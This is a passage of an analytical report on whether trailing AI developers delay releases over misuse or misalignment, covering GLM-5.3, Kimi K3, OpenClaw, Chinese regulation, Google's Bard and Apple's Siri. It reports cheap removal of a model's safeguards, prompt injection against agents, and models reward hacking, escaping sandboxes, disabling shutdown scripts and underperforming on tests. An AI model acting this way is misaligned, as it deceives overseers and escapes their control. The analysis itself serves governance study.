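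GLM-5.3 led in finding flaws by about ten of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a gap that could easily be chance in a single run. Its improvement in building attacks is far too large to be chance, but it remained well behind the two American models.

Accounts differ on who could use the model while Z.ai held back the weights. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), published four days after the announcement, describes a limited release to trusted partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI that also predates the release of the weights, lists the model as available through Z.ai's paid interface for software developers, its coding tool ZCode and a subscription costing $18 to $168 a month. Z.ai may have started with partners and then let in paying customers. By the time of the DeepLearning.AI article,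 Z.ai had also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash.

If subscribers could use GLM-5.3 during the hold, that suggests Z.ai was more worried about misuse than about the model misbehaving unprompted. A company can monitor its paying customers and cut off anyone who tries to attack a bank, but it loses that power once people can download the model, as Z.ai acknowledged. A company worried about misuse therefore has good reason to sell access while it holds back the weights. It would have much less reason to do so if it feared unprompted misbehaviour, because its subscribers would be exposed to that too.

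The weights appeared on the model-hosting site Hugging Face on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the announced date had already passed, but 28 August is exactly two weeks after the announcement, so any slip was small. Z.ai also dropped the permissive MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2.

Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), he takes the delay as a sign that Chinese developers are getting better at managing the risks of open weights. Wagner follows these companies closely, so the fact that he knew of no earlier case is good evidence that such delays had been rare or absent, at least in public.

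### How much did the hold cost?

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 59 days before it announced GLM-5.3. Holding back GLM-5.3's weights lengthened the interval between the two sets of weights by about a quarter, from 59 days to 73. That delay is a real disadvantage for a start-up whose rivals release a new model every few months.

But Z.ai might have waited for some of those two weeks anyway. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, eleven days later and only three days short of Z.ai's hold. If Wagner is right that Z.ai's announcement was the first of its kind, Moonshot had given no safety reason for its delay. A company has commercial reasons to sell a model for a week or two before anyone else can host it.

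Z.ai also had something to gain from announcing the danger. According to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the company had gone public in January 2026 and planned a second listing in Shanghai. By warning that its new model is almost too good at hacking, Z.ai also tells investors that the model rivals the best American ones. Axios adds that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models, which gave Chinese developers a reason to look responsible. These motives don't rule out sincere concern, but they make two weeks an upper limit on how long Z.ai waited because of safety.

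Even if an American company had given Z.ai a perfect misuse safeguard on 14 August, Z.ai could have released the weights at most fourteen days sooner. A method for making the model pursue its developer's aims would probably have saved no time, since Z.ai wasn't waiting for one.

### Safeguards that don't survive a download

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring normally run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the model can run it without them, with only the trained refusals in place.

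Those refusals turned out to be weak. Researchers at Anthropic report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

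Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it benefits if customers and governments distrust open ones. But government testers found similar weaknesses in earlier Chinese models, and Anthropic's measurements of GLM-5.3's skill are specific enough for others to check. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, did so in 56 of 410, a difference small enough to be chance. In 100 harder tasks, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded.

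Anthropic counted only finished attacks, and the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 percent. Z.ai reported 54.4 percent on the same benchmark because its score gives partial credit for each stage of an attack, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes, and combines what the model achieved over several tries. The 12 percent is the relevant figure for an attacker who needs a working exploit, although at that rate a few more tries may be enough.

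The two-week delay may still have done some good. Selected security partners could test the model before criminals could download it, and Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. The company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But two weeks is a short head start, because organisations may take months to install a fix. The weights also spread quickly. The model card shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, and other people have already made 37 compressed versions.

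Z.ai's delay looks more like a scheduled pause than a test the safeguards had to pass. The company set the release date before the two weeks of testing began. If it had been waiting until it judged the safeguards adequate, it would more naturally have left the date open. It could have extended the delay after bad results, and perhaps it would have, but it released the weights on time with safeguards that outsiders could easily defeat.

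### Moonshot removes hacking material from Kimi

The British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3's hacking skills before Moonshot published the model's weights. They released their results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due to be published. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks.

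The model wasn't very good at either. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, better than GLM-5.2's 24 percent, but never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target's machine. The best American models, tested with their safeguards disabled, reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. The network had no human defenders and alarms had no consequences, so a real company's network would be harder to break into.

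By late August DeepLearning.AI was calling Kimi K3 the leading open-weight model, so Moonshot had gone ahead with the release. This is one of the few cases where a government published a bad safety result before the weights came out. But the institutes had also found that Kimi K3 was well behind the most dangerous models, so Moonshot could reasonably have read the assessment as a reason to proceed.

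Moonshot acted differently with the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October, and removed cyberattack material from its training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's report *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The predecessor had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

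When a model's weights are open, removing dangerous material from its training data has an advantage over training it to refuse. An attacker can strip out the refusals and use the hacking ability that remains. A determined attacker could also put the missing material back through further training, but that would take more skill and data. Even so, 81 percent is a high score, and a model's hacking ability probably comes mostly from its general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

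Moonshot gave up some of the model's ability for safety, but the change doesn't seem to have delayed the release much. The weights came out on 4 November, twelve days after the launch, almost the same interval Moonshot had planned for Kimi K3. A better way to remove hacking skills would have preserved more of the model's ability but would hardly have sped up its release.

### Late and closed models in the spring

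Several Chinese open-weight models came out behind schedule in spring 2026, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its Qwen 3.6 flagship. Wagner's remark in August is evidence against interpreting this as caution, because it implies that he knew of no developer who had given safety as a reason for the delays.

The chip shortage explains the lateness better. Chinese developers were rationing their services that April, and adapting models to Huawei's chips also takes time. These explanations fit the timing but don't prove what delayed any particular model, and a developer might have had a safety problem it didn't mention.

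Alibaba's decision has a simple commercial explanation, since anyone can host an open model and undercut its developer, whereas customers who want a closed one have to pay Alibaba. Alibaba would probably not have sold access to the flagship if it considered the model misaligned. Fear of misuse would explain the decision better than misalignment, because a company can monitor users of a closed model. But the same fear should have kept Qwen 3.6's successor, Qwen 3.8 Max, closed, and Alibaba had published that model's weights by August.

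### How American companies held back

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could build cyberattacks. It gave the model to selected organisations that defend important software. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. Anthropic expected similar models to reach criminals eventually and wanted the defenders to have a head start.

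That head start lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3. The estimate agrees with an independent measurement by UK AISI, which found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months. Open models from 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. So a Chinese developer's two-week wait was short compared with the gap, which was shrinking anyway.

In June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), says that the public version, Fable 5, had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had considered the finished Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell widely, but sold a similar model once it could block the uses it feared. A trailing developer in the same position could have released its model up to two months earlier if someone had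 given it those safeguards.

But the method works only if the model stays on the developer's servers, because a company that publishes its weights can't force the people who download them to send risky requests elsewhere. Safeguards from the leader that are better suited to closed models would therefore do less to speed up open-weight releases.

Misalignment was probably the cause in only one case here, OpenAI's. In August 2026 the company paused parts of its work on Astra, its next flagship, shortly after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

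| Case | What the developer did | Length of the delay | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models, spring 2026 | released several late | no announced safety delay | probably chips or business |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 flagship | sold access, kept the weights | no planned end | probably business |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | planned to publish weights after launch | 11 days | no stated safety reason |
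| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | held back weights for testing | 14 days | misuse |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | removed hacking material, published weights after launch | 12 days | misuse, for the removal |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | limited access to defenders | about 2 months until a similar public model | misuse |
| OpenAI, Astra | paused parts of the work | temporary | probably misalignment |

The American delays were longer or reached further into development. This may reflect different attitudes to risk, but the American companies were also ahead, so they encountered the dangers first and had no rival's experience to reassure them. Waiting was also less risky for them, because a leading company may still be ahead after a month's pause, while a start-up may lose its customers to a competitor.

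### Signs of misalignment in models already released

Most published safety tests of Chinese models measure how well the models hack and whether they refuse requests to hack. A few examine what the models do without being asked.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, examined GLM-5.3 two months after the weights came out. In simulations, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, more than any other openly available model Irregular had tested. That result concerns misuse, but the model also cheated in separate tests, which is a sign of misalignment. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers both findings and reports that the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes the same evaluation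 and violations.

DeepLearning.AI reports that Z.ai studied GLM-5.3's attempts at reward hacking during training and tried to prevent them. It had a separate AI system grade the model's work, and counted the grader's verdict only if the grader also accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. According to the model card, Z.ai also took precautions when testing the model on CyberGym. It removed the projects' version histories and let the model reach only a few approved websites, "to prevent the agent from cheating".

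The document that presents GLM-5.3 to the public also explains how to stop it from cheating on tests. Z.ai expected that the model might cheat, blocked the ways of cheating it knew about, and published the weights on schedule. Its two-week hold was about hacking. This is the closest any Chinese developer came in 2026 to knowingly releasing a model with a misalignment problem.

It is still a mild example. Sensible engineers would take such precautions with any recent agent, and the card doesn't report how often GLM-5.3 cheated before or after training. Cheating on a coding test is far less serious than resisting shutdown. Z.ai's behaviour shows only that one Chinese start-up tolerated whatever ordinary reward hacking remained in August.

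Kimi K3 may have done something more serious by escaping from a test environment. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* mentions that independent security researchers found agents doing this, and links to a story about Kimi K3. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also escaped, and both companies paused some of their work. Moonshot had already planned to release Kimi K3 in July and could not have recalled the weights afterwards. Its next model came out in October with less hacking knowledge, which would limit the damage an escaped agent could do but wouldn't make it less inclined to escape.

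Concordia AI monitors many models over time, so its results are more useful for judging the industry than tests of one model. Developers kept releasing models in early 2026 even though its tests showed that safety against loss of control was stagnating, unlike safeguards against misuse. If developers had been holding models back until they were safer against loss of control, each new model should have tended to do better on those tests than the last.

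In August Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests might explain some of the rise, because Concordia had launched a new version of its monitoring platform a month earlier. But a rise is consistent with the other results, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were both far more capable than the models they replaced.

Chinese institutions have found weak safeguards too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested coding models for its November 2025 risk report, and most lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse, according to AI Safety in China. The report also named "alignment resistance" as a risk of frontier models. So Chinese developers and officials had heard about both problems from a source close to the government well before the summer's releases.

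### Why "released anyway" may not mean "would never wait"

A safety problem can delay a release only if the developer knows about it in time. The release of models that testers found unsafe therefore doesn't by itself show that Chinese developers would release a model despite known safety problems. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the release. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Anthropic and Irregular reported later still. These results came too late to affect the releases, although the developer could have run similar tests itself.

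That leaves two cases in which the developer clearly had a warning. Moonshot had the governments' results on Kimi K3 four days before it planned to publish the weights, and Z.ai knew about reward hacking in GLM-5.3. Only Z.ai's case concerns misalignment. These cases show that developers sometimes release models with known problems, but two are too few to conclude that they always would.

Outsiders also never see the models that developers don't release, so testing released models can't show whether faults ever stop a release. Suppose a company finishes ten models and shelves three because they can't be trusted. Testers could find faults in all seven released models and wrongly conclude that faults never stop a release.

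There is some reason to think that Z.ai keeps few finished models unreleased for long. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, estimates that the company probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. The dates support this. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which is GLM-5.2 with more training, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. That left little room for a long safety delay, unless most of the extra training took place before June. But Z.ai might have discarded earlier versions that cheated too much, and fixing them would have taken time that can't be seen from release dates. Lambert's estimate also doesn't cover large companies such as Alibaba or ByteDance, which may hold back models for longer.

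The failures so far may have been tolerable. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Some attacks may have gone undetected, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Still, a developer could conclude from that record that the release had done little harm and that the next one would be fine too. It might decide differently after a disaster, or if a model's tendency to cheat led to behaviour that could destroy the company's own servers.

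Chinese developers have responded when a danger became more obvious. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June without a safety delay, then held back GLM-5.3 in August after its exploit-building scores had more than doubled. Moonshot published Kimi K3 despite its weak safeguards, then removed hacking material from a successor that would otherwise have scored 90.5 percent. Both companies changed course within about three months. Hacking ability is easy to measure, and Z.ai's engineers could watch it rise from one version to the next. Developers have no comparably clear score for loss of control that they could use to decide when to stop.

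## Rules and caution among Chinese regulators, firms and armed forces

Even if a Chinese developer wouldn't delay a model on its own, regulators, customers or the armed forces may delay its use. The internet regulator can refuse to approve a chatbot, a state bank can forbid its staff to use an AI agent, and a general can decline to put a system into service. All three kinds of caution exist in China, but they mostly concern political speech, hackers or ordinary reliability rather than alignment.

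### How a chatbot gets approved

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator and, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the lead author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules. The CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI require a model's output to follow "socialist core values" and forbid content that threatens national unity, social stability or the government's authority.

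Before a company can legally launch a model in China, it must file the model with CAC and pass the regulator's tests. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, describes the standard behind these tests, in force since November 2025. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 risks and every language the service supports, and update them at least monthly. Some of the risks would be familiar to a Western developer, but violations of the core socialist values top the list. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the standard, checks whether a model answers that advocating human rights can threaten state power.

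Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite press reports of much larger numbers, with 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since 2,000 is only a minimum.

These tests examine what a model writes, so a model could pass them all and still fake its results or evade its operators when it works as an agent. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer therefore doesn't need CAC's approval to automate AI research with its own agents, although that is one of the uses where misalignment could do the most damage.

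### How long approval takes

The best evidence on waiting times comes from individual companies. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. Approval can't explain all of that delay of five and a half months, because the government was still writing the rules and Baidu was still improving the product. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the approval review the first time, for reasons that weren't very clear. It passed the second time, but the process took months.

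For established developers, the wait now seems shorter, or at least easier to plan around. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, a pace that would be hard to sustain if every new version spent months with CAC. Z.ai may have applied early, or CAC may not require a full new review for each version.

Companies still find the approval process a burden. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* lists filing models and complying with content rules among the Chinese industry's main concerns, alongside American chip restrictions and copyright. Approval has delayed some launches in China, probably by months in the worst cases. A better alignment method would shorten these delays only if it helped a model pass political tests.

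### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

Ball and Hackemann argue that it would. Alignment methods make a model behave as somebody intends, and nothing in the methods determines who that somebody is. Ball and Hackemann go through the three stages at which a developer can shape a model and find Chinese examples at each of them:

| Stage | Example of political control in China | Cost and effect |
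|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | companies filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of forbidden keywords | very expensive to redo, but the model never learns the material |
| Training the model to prefer some answers | companies prepare thousands of prompts that the model must refuse | cheaper and lasting, though further training can undo it |
| Controlling the model while it runs | the chatbot Yi-Large wrote an answer critical of Xi, then replaced it with a refusal | cheapest and easiest to change, but superficial |

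The leader's research could help most at the second stage. An earlier version of the Chinese standard, from 2024, required a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. Suppose a developer uses a keyword filter that refuses 97 percent of the forbidden questions but also 12 percent of the permitted ones, because the same words appear in harmless questions about history. The model would fail. A better training method might still refuse 97 percent of the forbidden questions but only 3 percent of the permitted ones. The model would then pass and the company could launch it, but it would be no less likely to cheat or resist shutdown.

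In practice, the gain would probably be small, because Chinese developers can already pass. The China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, a subject that the sample questions treat as a threat to national unity. GLM-4.5 and a version of DeepSeek's R1 gave stock replies about the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's Qwen3 also praised the government, but it recommended some Uyghur programmes. Alibaba may have trained Qwen3 more carefully in Chinese. But the China Media Project describes all three as chatbots approved for use in China, so it seems that a model can reach the market with imperfect political control.

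Ball and Hackemann also acknowledge the objection that governments can censor AI without alignment methods. China, for instance, keeps Western models out. Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because they consider it essential for preventing serious harm.

Better alignment methods could matter more for newer kinds of model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, tested DeepSeek's R1 with the company Ant Group. They found sensitive material in 6 percent of its reasoning processes and called this a new type of content risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A filter on the final answer doesn't change that reasoning. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason over a written policy before it answers, looks better suited to the problem. It would also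 be easy to adapt for censorship, mostly by rewriting the policy, whereas training based on human ratings would require new raters and new ratings. OpenAI has already published the method, so American secrecy could no longer keep it from Chinese developers.

With agents, political control and alignment overlap. When Tencent's version of the OpenClaw agent tried to get around China's internet censorship, it was going beyond its operator's limits. A method that reliably kept agents within such limits would serve censorship and also reduce the risk of losing control of them. So the claim that steerability speeds up deployment without making it safer holds for chatbots that merely recite approved opinions, but much less for agents. Some alignment methods, such as tests for whether a model sabotages its developer's code, would do little to help a developer meet political requirements.

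### What happened to OpenClaw

OpenClaw shows how Chinese officials react when people adopt an agent before anybody has approved it. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger developed OpenClaw as open-source software. It connects a language model to the user's files, web browser and messaging apps, and can keep working while the user is offline.

China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) attributes OpenClaw's rapid spread early in the year to cheap access to models, competition among cloud companies and official support for AI. Developers, small businesses and enthusiasts used it first, and cloud companies and local governments soon joined in. With some guidance, a person without technical training could install it in under an hour.

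The industry ministry's vulnerability database warned on 5 February that some versions of OpenClaw carried relatively high security risks. About five weeks later, government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) adds that several organisations had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

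State bodies showed real caution in telling their staff to avoid the software, even though it was free and worked well enough to start a craze. Small businesses were rushing to install the same program, which is good evidence that a country can contain both kinds of laggard.

Misalignment was a small part of the worry. In mid-March China's cybersecurity emergency team named four dangers: hidden instructions in web pages that trick the agent into leaking data, malicious plugins, known software flaws, and the agent misunderstanding what its user wants. Only the last could be misalignment, and it could equally be incompetence. Training agents to ignore hidden instructions would deal with the first. But a bank would still have faced the risks from plugins and software flaws, so even a very good alignment method would probably not have persuaded it to lift the ban.

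The government gave everyone else guidance rather than a ban. The Ministry of State Security published a "safe lobster farming manual", named after OpenClaw's nickname. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, drafted a practice guide on how to install, configure, use and uninstall OpenClaw, and how to choose a cloud service for it. AI Safety in China reports that the manual got more than a million views on one social network and that WeChat users forwarded an article about the emergency team's warning more than 100,000 times. Many users must therefore have known about the risks.

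By September the craze was over. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a Chinese technology outlet that called the program a "relic of the past", mainly because it was hard to use and expensive to run. The United States now has more copies running than China. This doesn't show how much Chinese use fell, because American use may have grown and some Chinese users may have switched to other agents. But the outlet's explanation fits the spring's chip shortage, which had already raised prices, better than it fits a safety gate.

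### What the rules on loss of control require

TC260 has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024, under CAC's guidance. Over three editions, loss of control has gone from a distant possibility to a list of incidents:

| Edition | Loss of control |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. |
| 2025 | This could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. Preventing loss of control becomes one of the governing principles. |
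| 2026 | Models have reportedly refused to shut down, hidden their abilities during tests and broken into real outside systems. |

The latest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describes these incidents in some detail. One model altered or disabled the script meant to shut it down. Others detected they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed their actions, to get a more favourable result. The committee also attributes some models' failure to absorb safety rules to insufficient alignment during training. In July, DigiChina found it unclear whether China's leaders were worried about alignment in the researchers' sense, but TC260, the technical committee that advises their regulator, clearly is.

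But the framework gives developers little reason to wait. The Carnegie Endowment said the 2025 edition was not binding regulation, though it might preview future standards and rules. The 2026 edition comes from the same committee, TC260, which describes its aim as building consensus on how to manage the risks. TC260 also calls innovation the first priority and wants regulators to leave room for mistakes. Its list of AI safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips, so in its terms, making AI safer can include getting more chips.

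Guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 are more specific. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), they name "operational loss of control" as a risk and call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They also require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. A developer can meet this requirement by improving its monitoring, but the requirement doesn't specify how bad a test result must be before the developer has to cancel a launch.

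The testing system leaves that decision to developers too. Chinese standards allow them to commission outside safety assessments. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said in an interview that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government. CAICT's tests are also voluntary, and it publishes most results without naming the models. In July 2025 it rated nine of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai as medium risk and two as high risk. A company is unlikely to lose customers over a bad rating that doesn't name its model. In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to its benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks.

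Days before the new framework, the CAC itself had warned about both loss of control and the use of AI in biology, Concordia AI reported on 10 September 2026. A month earlier, Kimi K3, China's best-known open model, had got around the British AI Security Institute's test sandbox, as The Straits Times reports. This was exactly the behaviour that officials were warning about. Moonshot still launched the next version in October and soon published its weights. There is no public sign that the warning or the framework delayed that release. China also introduced new export controls on AI in October, but Concordia AI concluded that they would not end open-weight releases.

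Some of the alarm in Beijing is about foreign AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on 13 September that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that he also warned that hostile uses of AI could threaten the country's political and ideological security. An official who fears American hacking tools may well want China to deploy more of its own AI to find security flaws before attackers do.

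A binding rule could still change this. A Chinese diplomat told the United Nations in August that the country was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed that the law require developers to monitor for catastrophic loss of control and take technical measures to prevent it. In March, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety led by the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called for anticipating frontier risks. If the group wrote a loss-of-control test into a mandatory standard, Chinese developers would have to solve at least some alignment problems before launch. An alignment method from the leading power might then save them months, but that power would have much less to fear from Chinese accidents if the test was good.

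### Driver assistance after the Xiaomi crash

A fatal crash in 2025 showed how Chinese regulators respond when an automated system visibly fails. On 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three university students. The car's driver-assistance system had been in control at 116 kilometres an hour until seconds before the crash.

In mid-April the industry ministry called in about 60 companies. Reuters reported that it told them to stop advertising "smart" or "autonomous" driving. It also required them to get approval before using remote software updates to test or upgrade driver assistance on cars they had already sold. Carmakers had been competing to release new features quickly, so this requirement was a gate in the sense used here, and it was imposed in less than three weeks.

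The rules were narrow, though, and drivers could keep using the systems they had. That September Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 cars and corrected the motorway-assistance software with an update. In December the ministry approved the first two models that can drive themselves in limited conditions, from Changan and BAIC. So nine months after the crash, Chinese regulators were allowing more automation than before, with tighter supervision.

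The crash seems to have involved ordinary reliability problems and a driver with too little time to react, and nothing suggests that the car's software was pursuing the wrong goal. It is still a useful comparison, because if an AI agent emptied thousands of Chinese bank accounts, Beijing would probably demand approval for updates to agents just as quickly. A developer with a working fix, possibly a method from abroad, could then return to the market sooner. But car crashes are unusually easy to see. When an agent fakes its results inside a laboratory, there are no victims to report, and the developer may be the only one who knows.

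### Does the army trust AI?

China's armed forces have more reason to hesitate than its start-ups, and a chip shortage is unlikely to be the main thing stopping them. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The Chinese defence experts who wrote them worried that AI systems were not trustworthy enough for war and could escalate a conflict by mistake. This is the best evidence that concerns closely related to alignment could hold back a trailing power.

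The same experts also described problems with military data, communications networks, sensors and testing, and feared that enemies would attack the systems. Any of these could delay deployment by itself. For example, an army that is still building the network for a drone swarm could not deploy the swarm sooner by trusting it more.

Journal articles are also an imperfect guide to what an army does, because experts who describe an obstacle are often asking for money to remove it. Bresnick and two other CSET researchers analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024 in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). The contracts show that doubts about trustworthiness haven't stopped the army from acquiring AI. They don't show that commanders trust AI to choose targets, since a contract may pay for research or logistics software.

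Official statements suggest caution about the most dangerous uses. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments to approach military AI cautiously, to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Chinese diplomats also have a strategic reason to say this, since a weaker military power gains if the stronger one holds back. But the Communist Party insists on absolute control of the army, so it has its own reason to distrust a weapon that might not obey.

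If distrust is keeping an autonomous weapon out of service, better alignment or a convincing test result, even a misleading one, could bring it into service sooner. The Chinese army could take alignment methods from published research or from the companies that sell it AI. An American developer that publishes a way to make office agents more trustworthy can't control who in China uses it.

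## Trailing Western AI companies

Google, Apple, xAI and Meta have all trailed in AI at some point since 2022. None of them faced export controls or Chinese content rules, which makes it easier to see whether doubts about a model's behaviour held them back. Such doubts delayed products at Google and Apple. But Google stopped waiting soon after a rival launched, and Apple's main problem was that its assistant often failed at its tasks.

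### Google waits, then hurries

Google presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. It let some people try a restricted version in 2022 but did not offer the public a general chatbot. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two of LaMDA's developers had pushed for a release and left when executives refused because they thought the chatbot fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness.

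OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days Google's staff were asking whether the company had missed its chance. At a staff meeting, chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean replied that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would harm it more, because people have to trust the answers they get from Google (Newsio 2022, carrying CNBC's report). According to the news site techyes (2022), Google's executives were worried about the technology's bias, toxicity and tendency to make things up.

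These faults are partly alignment problems, since developers don't want a model to produce a made-up answer instead of "I don't know." Training with human feedback can reduce both made-up answers and abuse, so Google comes closest of the four companies to having held back a product over unsolved alignment problems.

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bard still made things up. Its first advertisement contained an error about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard had urged Google not to launch it, and that a senior manager had overruled a risk assessment that found it wasn't ready.

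Google changed what it told people to expect from Bard. In early March, the head of Bard assured employees that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). If users don't think of a chatbot as a search engine, its mistakes may do less harm to the search engine's reputation. But Google didn't do much about how often Bard failed.

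Google released a chatbot to the public 22 months after it presented LaMDA and less than four months after ChatGPT came out. A method that made chatbots honest might have saved Google a year or more if it had arrived in 2021. By January 2023, it would have saved weeks at most, because Google was already about to launch.

Saying that its chatbot was too risky to release was less embarrassing for Google than admitting that a small rival had built a better one, and most early reviewers found Bard weaker than ChatGPT. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers questions directly could draw people away from pages of search advertisements.

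### Apple holds back Siri

In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a version of its assistant Siri that could look through a user's messages and take actions in apps. In March 2025 it announced that these features would take longer than expected. Daring Fireball, a blog about Apple, published the statement in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025).

Siri's chief gave staff the reason in a leaked meeting, saying that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time (Bloomberg, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025). Someone who made three requests a day would therefore see four to seven failures a week. The Siri chief added that competitors might have launched the features "in this state or worse".

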